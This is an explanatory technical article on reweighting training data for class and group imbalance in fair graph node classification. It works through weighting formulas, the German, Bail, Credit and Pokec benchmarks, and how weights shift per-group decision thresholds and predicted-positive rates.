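# Group reweighting for class and attribute imbalance in fair node classification, and its effect on predicted-positive rates

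## Imbalanced classes, imbalanced groups and how positive predictions are counted

Group reweighting is a method of training classifiers on data in which some groups of people are scarce. Training reduces a classifier's total error on examples with known labels. Reweighting makes errors on examples from scarce subgroups count more toward that total than errors on examples from common ones. Researchers use the method to make a classifier treat groups such as men and women more similarly.

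Reweighting can narrow the difference between two groups in how often the classifier gives them a favourable label. It can also raise or lower the overall rate of favourable labels. The usual fairness scores measure only the difference between groups, so a large change in the overall rate can go unnoticed.

Much of the recent work concerns people in networks. Such a network can be represented as a graph, in which each node is a person and each edge is a link between two people. The task is node classification, which means predicting a label for each node from its features and its connections.

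### How a graph neural network labels a person

Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, built such a graph from the records of 1,000 clients of a German bank. Each client is a node with 27 features, including loan size. Two clients share an edge if the similarity of their records reaches 80 percent of the highest similarity in the data. The task is to classify clients as good or bad credit risks.

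A graph neural network does this by message passing. Every client starts with a list of numbers, the client's own features. In each layer the network collects the lists of a client's neighbours, adds them up and combines the sum with the client's own list. In a simple version the rule is

new list = σ(A × own old list + B × sum of the neighbours' old lists)

where A and B are tables of numbers that training adjusts and σ is a fixed non-linear function. After one layer a client's list contains information about direct neighbours, and after two it also contains information about the neighbours' neighbours. A final step turns the last list into a probability, and the client gets the positive label if the probability passes a threshold, normally one half.

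Suppose savings, on a scale from 0 to 1, are the only feature, and a layer takes the midpoint between a client's own value and the average of the neighbours' values. A client with savings of 0.2 comes out at 0.5 if the neighbours average 0.8, but at 0.15 if they average 0.1. The prediction may well differ between the two cases, even though the client is the same.

Group membership can enter predictions by this route even if the model never receives it as a feature. People in real networks tend to connect with others of their own race, sex or age, as Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, point out, and message passing then makes the members of a group look more alike to the classifier. In a graph of credit card holders, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FairGSE*, counted about 96 links per person on average, of which fewer than four ran between the younger and the older group. (Unequal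 group sizes alone would also make such links rarer, so the figure overstates people's preference for their own age.)

### Scarce labels, scarce groups and association

A sensitive attribute, written s, is a trait such as sex, race or age on which predictions should not depend. In *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) divide the training examples into subgroups, each containing all examples with the same label, written y, and the same value of s. With two labels and two values of s, there are four subgroups.

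A subgroup can be small for different reasons. Class imbalance means that one label is much more common than the other. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced node classification on graphs with graph neural networks*, describe this as the usual state of real graphs. Attribute imbalance means that one demographic group has many more examples than another. Label and group are associated when the base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, differs between groups. Any of these can occur without the others, as some invented counts for 1,000 people show.

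| Situation | Group A, positive | Group A, negative | Group B, positive | Group B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce label only | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Scarce group only | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| Association only | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Scarce label and scarce group, no association | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

In the first row, negatives are rare, but the groups are equally large and both have a base rate of 90 percent. In the second, group B is a tenth of the population and both groups have a base rate of 50 percent. The third row has 500 people in each group and 500 with each label, but the base rate is 80 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. Counting labels and groups separately would not reveal this difference.

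The last row is the most likely to mislead. Only ten people in it are negative members of group B, and a weighting rule that depends only on subgroup size would give them the largest weights in the table. But the base rate is 90 percent in both groups, so a person's group carries no information about the label. Small subgroups are therefore not by themselves evidence that label and group are associated. Li and colleagues treat imbalance across demographic groups as a significant source of unfairness in graph neural networks, which may be right for their data.

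### Counting positive predictions

The predicted-positive rate is the share of a group, or of everyone, that the classifier labels positive. Of the 1,000 people in the "association only" row, a classifier might label 390 members of group A positive, 360 of them correctly, and 110 members of group B positive, 70 of them correctly. The predicted-positive rate would then be 78 percent in group A, 22 percent in group B and 50 percent overall.

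The statistical parity gap, also called the demographic parity gap, is the absolute difference between two groups' predicted-positive rates:

|P(ŷ = 1 given s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 given s = 1)|

where ŷ is the predicted label. In the example it is 56 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people whose true label is positive, so it is the absolute difference between the groups' true positive rates. The classifier finds 360 of the 400 true positives in group A (90 percent) and 70 of the 100 in group B (70 percent), which gives a gap of 20 points.

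Two further rates count mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that the classifier labels positive: 30 of 100 in group A, 40 of 400 in group B. The false negative rate is the share of true positives that it labels negative, 10 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B. All of these quantities hang together, because within any group

predicted-positive rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

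For group A, the predicted-positive rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A classifier with no errors would still have a statistical parity gap of 60 points on these people, the difference between the groups' base rates, and an equal opportunity gap of zero. Closing the statistical parity gap here requires misclassifying some people, and which people is an open question.

Neither gap measures the false positive rate separately. Terminology in the literature can obscure this. Li and colleagues call the equal opportunity condition "equalized odds", although equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates.

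If the classifier labels everyone positive, both groups have a predicted-positive rate and a true positive rate of 100 percent, so both gaps are zero, but the false positive rate is also 100 percent. Ye and colleagues make this point about graph neural networks. A classifier that labels everyone negative also has gaps of zero, but it misses every actual positive. Any rule that assigns positive labels at random, at the same rate in both groups, has gaps of zero apart from chance, because the gaps are differences between the groups and the shared rate cancels out.

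Accuracy gives limited protection against this. If 78 percent of people are truly positive, labelling everyone positive gives 78 percent accuracy and an F1 score of about 0.88 out of 1. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of errors. On the credit card graph, Ye and colleagues found that one published fairness method labelled 99.8 percent of the true negatives positive.

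### The benchmark graphs and their labels

Most experiments on fair node classification use some of the same five graphs. Agarwal and colleagues built German, Bail (which they call Recidivism) and Credit. The other two come from Pokec, a Slovak social network. Each covers one province, and its edges are friendships. In the table below, the node and edge counts come from Agarwal and colleagues for the first three graphs and from *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) for the Pokec graphs. The positive shares for Credit and Pokec come from Ye and colleagues.

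| Graph | People | Links | Sensitive attribute | Meaning of the positive label | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 22,242 | Sex | Good credit risk | 70% |
| Bail | 18,876 | 321,308 | Race (Black or white) | Probably reoffending | 34–40% (estimate) |
| Credit | 30,000 | 1,436,858 | Age (up to 25, or over 25) | Very probably no default | 78% |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 617,958 | Region | A field of work | 54% |
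| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 517,047 | Region | A field of work | 51% |

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* that the case for statistical parity assumes positive predictions are beneficial decisions. In several of these graphs, that assumption is doubtful or false, and published descriptions of the labels conflict.

The German dataset is the clearest example. The documentation in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) codes good risks as 1 and bad risks as 2, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) names "good" as the positive class, with 2.33 good clients for every bad one. The documentation's cost table sets the cost of accepting a bad client at five times that of turning away a good one. By that measure, labelling all 1,000 clients good costs 1,500 units (300 bad clients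 at 5 each) and labelling them all bad costs 700, although both have fairness gaps of zero.

The German data have other defects. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same records, warns of severe coding errors in the older version. Bad credits are heavily oversampled, so 70 percent was not the bank's real share of good loans. Single men and women who are not single share one code, so nobody can recover a client's sex from the data. Researchers still use that field to sort clients into male and female, as *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) does in its study of trade-offs between performance and fairness. A gap between "men" and "women" in the German data is therefore a gap between two groups that partly mix the sexes.

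In the graph version of Credit, a positive is almost certainly someone who pays, which reverses the coding in the underlying table. The target in that table is default in the following month, as in the copy that imodels' *credit-card* provides, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the task as predicting whether someone will default on a card payment. But 78 percent of the people in the graph version are positive, and it is hard to believe that more than three quarters of a bank's card holders were about to default. Ye and colleagues report the 78 percent, yet they describe a model that labels nearly everyone positive as one that takes nearly all customers for defaulters. On the more plausible reading, the model takes nearly all of them for reliable payers, an error that harms the lender rather than the customers.

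The positive class is harder to identify in the Bail dataset. All its defendants had already been released on bail by US state courts between 1990 and 2009, yet *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024) presents the task as predicting who will receive bail. Agarwal and colleagues describe the task in one place as separating "bail" from "no bail" according to the risk of violent crime, and in another as predicting who will commit a crime, violent or not, after release. They do not specify which outcome is coded 1.

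Published scores at least show how common the positive label is on Bail. One variant of the method of Li and colleagues reached an accuracy of 93.99 percent and an F1 score of 91.93 percent. Solving the F1 formula shows that true positives were about 34 percent of the test nodes. Errors were another 6 percent, so even if every error was a missed positive, positives were at most about 40 percent. They are therefore the minority on Bail, whereas they are the majority on German and Credit. The graph's other name, Recidivism, and the second description of the task both suggest that 1 stands for reoffending. If so, a positive prediction is unfavorable to the defendant, and a higher predicted-positive rate means more people marked as dangerous.

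On Pokec, the label is a user's field of work, and neither predicted class gives the user a benefit, as a loan approval would. Equal predicted-positive rates across regions can still show that predictions do not depend on region.

Results reported for Credit may not come from the same network, since Agarwal and colleagues list 1,436,858 edges, Dong and colleagues 200,526 and Li and colleagues 152,377. The edges in German, Bail and Credit may also add little information, because they only reflect how similar people's features are. Qian and colleagues found that a plain neural network with no access to the edges predicted about as well as a standard graph neural network on these three datasets, or better.

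### What the training sets contain

The labelled nodes used to train a classifier need not have the same mix of labels as the whole graph. Li and colleagues reuse the split of Agarwal and colleagues and have only 100 labelled training nodes on Bail and 4,000 on Credit. In node classification, round totals like these often come from drawing the same number of nodes from each class. But neither team's paper describes how the nodes were drawn, and nor does the front page of Agarwal and colleagues' code repository.

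The test sets are not balanced in that way. The method that labelled almost every Credit test node positive had an accuracy of 77.9 percent, which is possible only if about 78 percent of those nodes are positive. The estimate for Bail also comes from test scores.

If the training sets are balanced, the classifier's scores are based on even odds of a client being good or bad, while the odds on the German test set are 7 to 3 in favour of good. Its scores for being good are therefore too low. For example, a score of 40 percent means odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying by 7/3 gives 14 to 9, or a chance of about 61 percent. With a threshold of one half, the classifier labels this client bad even though the client is more likely to be good. The shift is larger on Credit, where a score of 25 percent would correspond to a true chance of about 54 percent. On Bail, the scores would be too high, and the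 classifier would label too many people positive.

An "unweighted" baseline trained on such a set would already have had its classes balanced by selection. Weights could then correct only for scarce groups and for association between group and label, so a comparison with the baseline would understate the effect of class balancing on the predicted-positive rate. Anyone who reruns these experiments should first count the training labels in each subgroup. This is quick on Bail, where 100 nodes are spread over four subgroups, an average of 25 in each.

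## Four ways to weight subgroups and the training data each one produces

The standard weighting formulas require only the number of labelled training examples in each subgroup. They give each of the N examples a weight w(s, y) that depends only on its subgroup, and training then minimises

weighted error = (1/N) × sum over all examples of w(s, y) × error on the example

An example with weight 2 affects this total as much as two identical examples with weight 1. A set of weights therefore describes a different training set, in which some people appear more often and others less. If P(s, y) is a subgroup's share of the real examples, and the weights average 1 across all examples, the subgroup's share of the weighted data is

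Q(s, y) = w(s, y) × P(s, y).

Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change which classifier has the lowest weighted error, so published versions of a formula often differ by such a constant. (It can matter if training also penalises large parameters, because the penalty then counts for relatively less or more.)

The following invented training set of 1,000 nodes shows what each formula does.

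| | Positive | Negative | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 30 | 170 | 200 | 15% |
| Group b | 320 | 480 | 800 | 40% |
| Everyone | 350 | 650 | 1,000 | 35% |

Positive labels and members of group a are both scarce here, and label and group are associated, with base rates that differ by 25 percentage points.

### The four formulas

In the table below, n(y) is the number of examples with label y, n(s) is the number in group s, and n(s, y) is the number in group s with label y.

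| Scheme | Weight | Purpose | Weighted share Q(s, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-only inverse frequency | N / 2n(y) | Equal total weight for both labels | ½ × P(s given y) |
| Attribute-only inverse frequency | N / 2n(s) | Equal total weight for both groups | ½ × P(y given s) |
| Subgroup inverse frequency | N / 4n(s, y) | Equal total weight for all four subgroups | ¼ |
| Independence ratio | n(s) × n(y) / (N × n(s, y)) | No association between label and group | P(s) × P(y) |

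Applied to the 1,000 nodes, the formulas give these weights, with the weighted size of each subgroup in brackets:

| Scheme | a, positive | a, negative | b, positive | b, negative | Weighted base rates, a and b | Positive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 (30) | 1 (170) | 1 (320) | 1 (480) | 15% and 40% | 35% |
| Class-only | 1.43 (43) | 0.77 (131) | 1.43 (457) | 0.77 (369) | 25% and 55% | 50% |
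| Attribute-only | 2.50 (75) | 2.50 (425) | 0.63 (200) | 0.63 (300) | 15% and 40% | 27.5% |
| Subgroup inverse frequency | 8.33 (250) | 1.47 (250) | 0.78 (250) | 0.52 (250) | 50% and 50% | 50% |
| Independence ratio | 2.33 (70) | 0.76 (130) | 0.88 (280) | 1.08 (520) | 35% and 35% | 35% |

Class-only weights are the usual remedy for a scarce label. The Python library scikit-learn provides them as the "balanced" option of *sklearn.utils.class_weight.compute_class_weight*, and its developers credit the idea to King and Zeng's 2001 work on rare events. The formula does not include group membership, so in the example it multiplies the odds of a positive label by 650/350, or about 1.86, in both groups. Group a's odds rise from 0.18 to 0.33 and group b's from 0.67 to 1.24. Group b's odds are still 3.8 times group a's, but the gap between the base rates widens from 25 percentage points to about 31.

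Class-only weights do not always widen the gap. Suppose group a had 100 members, 70 of them positive, and group b had 900 members, 180 of them positive. Class-only weights would then narrow the gap from 50 percentage points to about 45, because group a's base rate is already high and has less room to rise.

Attribute-only weights leave each group's base rate unchanged, since everyone in a group gets the same weight. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) point out that this kind of balancing does not capture the association between group and label. They tested it on short biographies from the web, with gender as the sensitive attribute and 28 professions as the labels. The average difference between men's and women's true positive rates fell only from 16.0 to 15.6 points.

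Attribute-only weights change the overall share of positives. In the example, it falls from 35 to 27.5 percent because the scheme gives more weight to group a, where positives are rarer. Someone who adopts the scheme to help a small group could therefore end up with the same gap between groups and a smaller share of positive labels in the weighted data.

The other two schemes both close the gap. For independence-ratio weights, the proof takes one line:

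Q(s, y) = [P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)] × P(s, y) = P(s) × P(y)

Label and group are independent under Q because Q is the product of P(s) and P(y). Summing Q over the labels gives P(s), and summing it over the groups gives P(y), so the weighting preserves group sizes and label frequencies. Each group's weighted base rate is P(s) × P(y = 1) / P(s) = P(y = 1), which is 35 percent in the example.

For subgroup inverse-frequency weights, the same substitution gives

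Q(s, y) = [1 / 4P(s, y)] × P(s, y) = ¼

and each group's weighted base rate is ¼ / (¼ + ¼) = ½, whatever it was before. Label and group are again independent, because ¼ = ½ × ½, but neither of the original marginals survives. A classifier trained on weighted data tends to reproduce the weighted base rates, so the choice between 35 and 50 percent also matters for how many people it labels positive.

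### How the formulas are related

The inverse-frequency weight of a subgroup is the product of the other three weights:

1 / 4P(s, y) = [1 / 2P(y)] × [1 / 2P(s)] × [P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)]

For a positive member of group a, this is 1.43 × 2.50 × 2.33 = 8.33. Inverse-frequency weighting therefore balances the labels, balances the groups and removes the association between them. Someone who wants only equal base rates also gets the other two corrections, and it is the label balancing that moves the common base rate away from 35 percent.

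Some of the factors equal 1 if the labels, the groups, or both are balanced. In the "association only" row of the earlier table, with subgroups of 400, 100, 100 and 400, the two labels are equally common, and so are the two groups. Ratio weights and inverse-frequency weights are therefore identical, at 0.625 for the large subgroups and 2.5 for the small ones. In the row with subgroups of 810, 90, 90 and 10, there is no association to remove, so every ratio weight is 1. Inverse-frequency weights give each of the ten negative members of group B a weight of 25 and lower the base rate in both groups from 90 to 50 percent. The statistical parity gap of the labels is zero before and after weighting.

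Other schemes combine only some of the factors. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) uses weights proportional to n(s) / n(s, y), which is equivalent to multiplying ratio weights by class-only weights. In the example, this gives weighted subgroups of 100, 100, 400 and 400. Both groups have a base rate of 50 percent, but group b is still four times as large as group a. Han and colleagues describe a scheme they call conditional balance, which multiplies ratio weights by attribute-only weights. The weighted subgroups are then 175, 325, 175 and 325, so the groups are equally large and both have a base rate of 35 percent. Conditional balance removes the association because each group makes up the same share of the positives as of the negatives. Li and colleagues prove that this condition is enough for independence, as is an equal base rate in every group.

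Yu and colleagues want a base rate of one half because they aim for equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates across groups). They assume a logistic regression that can fit each group separately, and show that equalized odds, measured on the model's average scores, then require the same weighted base rate in every group. If that rate is one half, then in each group's training data the average score of the actual positives falls short of 1 by as much as the average score of the actual negatives exceeds 0, so the two averages add up to 1. This does not guarantee equalized odds, because the averages could be 0.8 and 0.2 in one group and 0.7 and 0.3 in another.

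When there are only two labels, Han and colleagues' own scheme balances the groups among the positives and leaves the negatives unchanged, since equal opportunity concerns only people whose true label is positive. In the example, positive members of group a would get a weight of 5.83 and those in group b a weight of 0.55. The weighted base rates would be 51 percent in group a and 27 percent in group b, which reverses the original association instead of removing it. With more than two labels, the scheme applies the same correction to every label and becomes conditional balance.

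### Where ratio weights come from

Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy introduced independence-ratio weights in a 2009 workshop paper, *Building classifiers with independency constraints*. They wanted an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) compared this weighting method, which they call reweighing, with other ways of correcting training data.

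They explain the method with ten job applicants. Four of the five men got the job, but only two of the five women did, a gap of 40 percentage points. Half of the applicants are women and 60 percent of all applicants were successful, so if success were independent of sex, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the data. Their actual share is 20 percent, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for unsuccessful women, 0.75 for successful men and 2 for the one unsuccessful man. In the weighted data, three out of five women and three out of five men got the job.

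The same paper describes an alternative, called massaging, that changes labels. A preliminary model ranks the applicants by their chance of success. The method then relabels the highest-ranked unsuccessful woman as successful and the lowest-ranked successful man as unsuccessful. In this example, one swap closes the gap. Kamiran and Calders consider massaging "rather intrusive", and weights achieve the same balance without changing any labels.

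Both methods are designed to keep the total number of positives unchanged. Kamiran and Calders assume that a classifier's share of positive predictions should be similar to the share of positive labels in the data, because positive decisions often use up limited resources, such as a bank's loans or a university's places. They also assume that the sensitive attribute should be used in training but not at prediction time, partly because openly treating groups differently could expose the user to legal liability.

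The assumption about the overall rate is sensible for a university that can admit 350 of every 1,000 applicants. It is less clearly right for a medical test, where the number of positive results should depend on how many people are ill, or for data in which past discrimination has made positive labels too rare. But it is at least explicit, whereas inverse-frequency weights imply an overall rate of one half regardless of how many loans or places are available.

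Ratio weights are still used, almost unchanged. AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, includes them under the name Reweighing, for data with two labels and groups that the user marks as privileged or unprivileged. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to simulate who is made worse off by reweighting.

### Resampling instead of weighting

Weights are useful only if the training method can use them, which *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, lists as a limitation of Reweighing. For other methods, Kamiran and Calders propose changing the data instead. They calculate how large each subgroup would be if class and group were independent, then sample each subgroup at random, with replacement, to that size. In the 1,000-node example, the new training set would contain 70 positive and 130 negative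 members of group a, and 280 positive and 520 negative members of group b.

This procedure, called uniform sampling, is equivalent to weighting when averaged over many draws, but any single draw adds chance variation. For instance, a draw of 130 with replacement from the 170 negative members of group a would leave out about 79 of them, whereas weighting would keep all 170 at a weight of 0.76.

Kamiran and Calders also describe preferential sampling, which produces the same subgroup sizes but duplicates or removes the people closest to the border between the two predicted labels instead of picking people at random. It does this on the theory that discrimination most often affects borderline cases. Preferential sampling gives the same joint distribution of label and group as ratio weighting, but it differs from ratio weighting because it changes the distribution of features within each subgroup.

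Inverse-frequency weights also have resampling counterparts. Han and colleagues shrink every subgroup to the size of the smallest, which would leave 30 nodes in each subgroup of the example, or 120 out of 1,000. For node classification, Li and colleagues instead repeat nodes until every subgroup is as large as the largest. The example would then have four subgroups of 480, or 1,920 nodes, with each positive member of group a appearing 16 times on average. They also copy each node's edges, so the graph changes along with the set of labels. They warn that down-sampling discards useful information, while repeated nodes and large weights can both lead to overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples instead of learning general patterns.

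A method called Fair-SMOTE avoids exact copies by generating synthetic members of the small subgroups, but this takes much longer. On a census dataset of 48,842 people, Yu and colleagues measured a typical running time of 143 seconds for Fair-SMOTE, compared with 1.2 seconds for ratio weights.

### Weights that also depend on features

All members of a subgroup get the same ratio weight, even if they have little else in common. Liang, Hsieh and Lee (2024), in *A refined reweighing technique for nondiscriminatory classification*, see two problems with this. Other features can serve as proxies for group membership, so some dependence on the group may remain in the weighted data. Users also have no setting for trading fairness against accuracy.

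Their method assigns a separate weight to every combination of categorical features, label and group. A linear programme, a standard technique for minimising a quantity under linear constraints, finds the weights that minimise

(differences between the groups among people with the same features) + λ × (total distance from the ratio weights).

The differences in the first term are in how common each label is after weighting. The weights within each subgroup must add up to n(s) × n(y) / N, the same total as with ratio weights. In the 1,000-node example, the 30 positive members of group a would still have a total weight of 70, but one member's weight could be 4 and another's 1. The weighted joint distribution of label and group is therefore the same as with ratio weights, so label and group are still independent and have the same marginals. Only the distribution within subgroups changes. With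 a very large λ, the method returns the ratio weights, and a smaller λ allows larger departures from them.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the result with the COMPAS data, 5,278 criminal records that ProPublica published. The positive label means that a person did not reoffend. Black people who did not reoffend have a ratio weight of 1.13. With λ = 0.5, the refined weight is 2.40 for those aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and more than three prior offences, but stays at 1.13 for those with the same age range and charge but one to three priors. White people who reoffended have a ratio weight of 1.21, which rises to 1.82 for those aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no priors.

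Numerical features such as age require an additional step, which lowers the weights of people with common values and raises those of people with rare ones. The average weight for each combination of the other characteristics stays the same. A factor t between 0 and 1 controls the strength of this adjustment, and t = 0 switches it off.

The gains over plain ratio weights appear to be small. Liang and colleagues call the improvement on COMPAS marginal. In their simulations, the relative difference between the groups' predicted-positive rates fell by at least a quarter, but it was already so small that every improvement was below 0.01. The simulated classifiers were barely better than random guessing.

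The time needed to solve the refinement's linear programme grows exponentially with the number of categorical features, so Liang and colleagues leave out strongly correlated features or handle them in the step for numerical features. Rare combinations of feature values are a more basic problem, because the weights can overreact to very small counts. On the German credit data, which covers only 1,000 people, results varied more between test runs with ratio weights and refined weights than with the other methods. In a graph neural network, the combinations would be rarer still if they had to include the features of a person's neighbours.

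### Damped weights

A simpler way to avoid extreme weights is to raise them to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 all weights are 1, and with α = 1 they are unchanged. For ratio weights, a group's weighted odds of a positive label are

(group's own odds)^(1 − α) × (overall odds)^α

so on a logarithmic scale α moves each group part of the way from its own odds to the overall odds. With α = ½, the largest ratio weight in the 1,000-node example falls from 2.33 to 1.53. The weighted base rates are about 24 percent in group a and 37 percent in group b, a gap of 14 points instead of 25, and the overall share of positives stays close to 35 percent.

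For inverse-frequency weights, the formula uses odds of 1 (a base rate of one half) in place of the overall odds. Taking square roots lowers the largest weight from 8.33 to 2.89. The weighted base rates are then 30 and 45 percent, and the overall share of positives is 40 percent. Damping the weights this way therefore reduces their effect on both the gap and the overall rate. Full ratio weights are better for closing the gap without changing the overall rate, and their maximum weight is smaller.

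A cap affects only the largest weights. With a cap of 5 on the inverse-frequency weights, the positive members of group a would have a total weight of 150 instead of 250, and nothing else would change. Group a's weighted base rate would be 37.5 percent and group b's 50 percent. The cap brings back a gap between the groups' base rates by reducing the weight of the smallest subgroup.

### More groups, more labels and very small subgroups

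The formulas extend to more than two labels or groups. The ratio formula and its proof do not change. With K labels and G groups, the inverse-frequency weight becomes N / (K × G × n(s, y)), and each label makes up 1/K of every group in the weighted data. Each of the 28 professions in Han and colleagues' biographies then has the same total weight, however many biographies it has.

Weighting is harder with several sensitive attributes. Kamiran and Calders limited their method to one binary attribute, and noted that black women might be disadvantaged while white women are favoured. Yu and colleagues treat every combination of attributes as its own group, so sex and race with two values each give four groups and eight subgroups. Independence across these combined groups implies independence from sex alone and from race alone, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose there are 100 people in each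 combined group, and 70 white men, 30 white women, 30 black men and 70 black women have positive labels. The base rate is 50 percent for men, women, white people and black people alike, so ratio weights for either attribute alone would all be 1, and the 40-point differences between the combined groups would remain.

Each additional attribute makes the subgroups smaller and their weights less certain. On Bail, a second binary attribute would halve the average subgroup from 25 training nodes to 12.5. Under the four-subgroup formula, a subgroup with five of the 100 training nodes has an inverse-frequency weight of 100 / (4 × 5) = 5. One node fewer would raise the weight to 6.25 and one more would lower it to 4.17, so the weight depends noticeably on which nodes happen to be in the training set.

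Large weights also concentrate training on a few people. In the 1,000-node example, inverse-frequency weights make each positive member of group a count as much as 16 negative members of group b, and a single wrong label counts just as heavily. A formula from survey statistics roughly estimates how many equally weighted nodes would contain the same information, by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Under ratio weights, the 1,000 nodes are equivalent to about 934 equally weighted ones, but under inverse-frequency weights to only about 360.

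Han and colleagues warn that equal weighting of all subgroups is "highly vulnerable to the size of minority groups", and their experiment with biographies supports this. Accuracy was 82.3 percent without weights, 79.4 percent with conditional balance and 74.7 percent with equal weights for all 56 subgroups. Equal weights reduced the gap in true positive rates the most, to 7.4 points, compared with 9.7 for conditional balance. Ionescu and colleagues did not examine combined groups, and they note that small groups and extreme weights might increase the harms they found.

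None of the fixed formulas works when a subgroup is empty. If group a had no positive examples, the formulas would divide by zero, and no weight could raise the group's base rate above zero. The options are then to merge groups, collect more labels or give up on exact balance.

Counting also fails when the sensitive attribute is continuous, because almost every value is unique. *FairReweighing* (2025) replaces the counts with estimates of how densely the data lie around each value. In one experiment, the attributes were the percentages of black, white and Asian residents in US communities. Depending on how the density was estimated, a measure of unfair dependence on the percentage of black residents fell from 0.201 to 0.051 or 0.022, and the share of variation in the outcome that the model explained fell from 64 percent to 53 or 49 percent.

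## How weights move the decision threshold for each group

If a classifier estimates probabilities and can use group membership as a feature, training it on weighted data has the same effect as giving each group its own decision threshold. Classifiers of this kind are common, and the change in their predictions is easy to calculate.

The calculation uses odds. A positive label with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of one half, negative below it and positive above it.

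### The log-odds shift

Consider the people in group s who share the features x. Let P(x, s, y) be the share of real examples that have these features, this group and the label y. In the weighted data, their share is proportional to w(s, y) × P(x, s, y). Dividing the positives by the negatives gives the weighted odds:

weighted odds = [w(s, 1) × P(x, s, 1)] / [w(s, 0) × P(x, s, 0)] = [w(s, 1) / w(s, 0)] × real odds

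The first factor does not contain x. Weighting therefore multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same number, whatever their features. On the logarithmic scale, it adds a constant:

log-odds shift for group s = ln[w(s, 1) / w(s, 0)]

A classifier with a threshold of one half labels someone positive if the weighted odds exceed 1, which happens if the real odds exceed w(s, 0) / w(s, 1). Expressed as a real probability, the threshold is

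threshold for group s = w(s, 0) / [w(s, 0) + w(s, 1)].

In the 1,000-node example, positive members of group a have a ratio weight of 2.33 and negative members have a weight of 0.76. Dividing the positive weight by the negative weight gives 3.05, which has a logarithm of 1.12. The threshold is 0.76 / (0.76 + 2.33), or about 0.25. The same calculation applies to the other schemes.

| Scheme | Shift for a | Shift for b | Threshold for a | Threshold for b |
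|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attribute-only | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Class-only | +0.62 | +0.62 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Independence ratio | +1.12 | −0.21 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Subgroup inverse frequency | +1.73 | +0.41 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Suppose one person in each group has a true 30 percent probability of being positive. Without weights, the classifier labels both negative. With ratio weights, it labels the member of group a positive and the member of group b negative, although nobody explicitly set different thresholds. This may be illegal in credit and employment. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) note in *Fairness May Backfire* that laws against disparate treatment in such areas forbid explicitly using sensitive attributes to make predictions, including to choose thresholds.

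A group's threshold depends only on the ratio of its two weights, so multiplying both by a constant doesn't move it. Attribute-only weights therefore leave the thresholds unchanged. They change the share of positives in the weighted data, but not the predictions of a classifier that sees the attribute. For the same reason, *FairBalance* weights give the same thresholds as inverse-frequency weights, and conditional balance gives the same thresholds as ratio weights. Raising weights to a power α multiplies the shift by α.

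### Closing the gap and changing the level

For ratio weights, the shift simplifies to

ln(overall odds) − ln(group's own odds)

where both odds come from the base rates. Ionescu and colleagues use this formula to explain which groups ratio weights affect most. Groups with below-average base rates move up and groups with above-average base rates move down, so the groups move toward each other. The larger group dominates the overall base rate and is therefore already close to it, which leaves most of the movement to the smaller group. In their simulations, a group with a base rate of 13.5 percent had a shift of −0.26 when it was a fifth of the population, but a group with the higher base rate had a shift of only −0.07 when it was the other four fifths.

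For inverse-frequency weights, the shift is

−ln(group's own odds)

and the threshold is exactly the group's own base rate, 0.15 for group a and 0.40 for group b. This shift equals the ratio shift plus −ln(overall odds), which is the class-only shift. For group a the sum is 1.12 + 0.62, and for group b it is −0.21 + 0.62, apart from rounding. The second term is the same for every group. It moves everyone up if positives are rare and down if they are common, and it disappears only if exactly half of all labels are positive.

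The direction of the shift therefore depends on which label the dataset codes as positive. In the Credit graph, 78 percent of labels are positive, so the common term is ln(22/78), or −1.27, and fewer people get the positive label. In Bail, positives are the minority, so the same formula raises the number of positive predictions, which probably means more defendants are marked as likely to reoffend. Both results assume that the training labels have the same mix as the whole graph. If the training set has equal numbers of positives and negatives, the common term is zero.

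### Weights as costs

A threshold other than one half makes sense if the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the connection between costs, thresholds and training data. If correct predictions cost nothing, the cheapest policy is to predict a positive label whenever its probability exceeds

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

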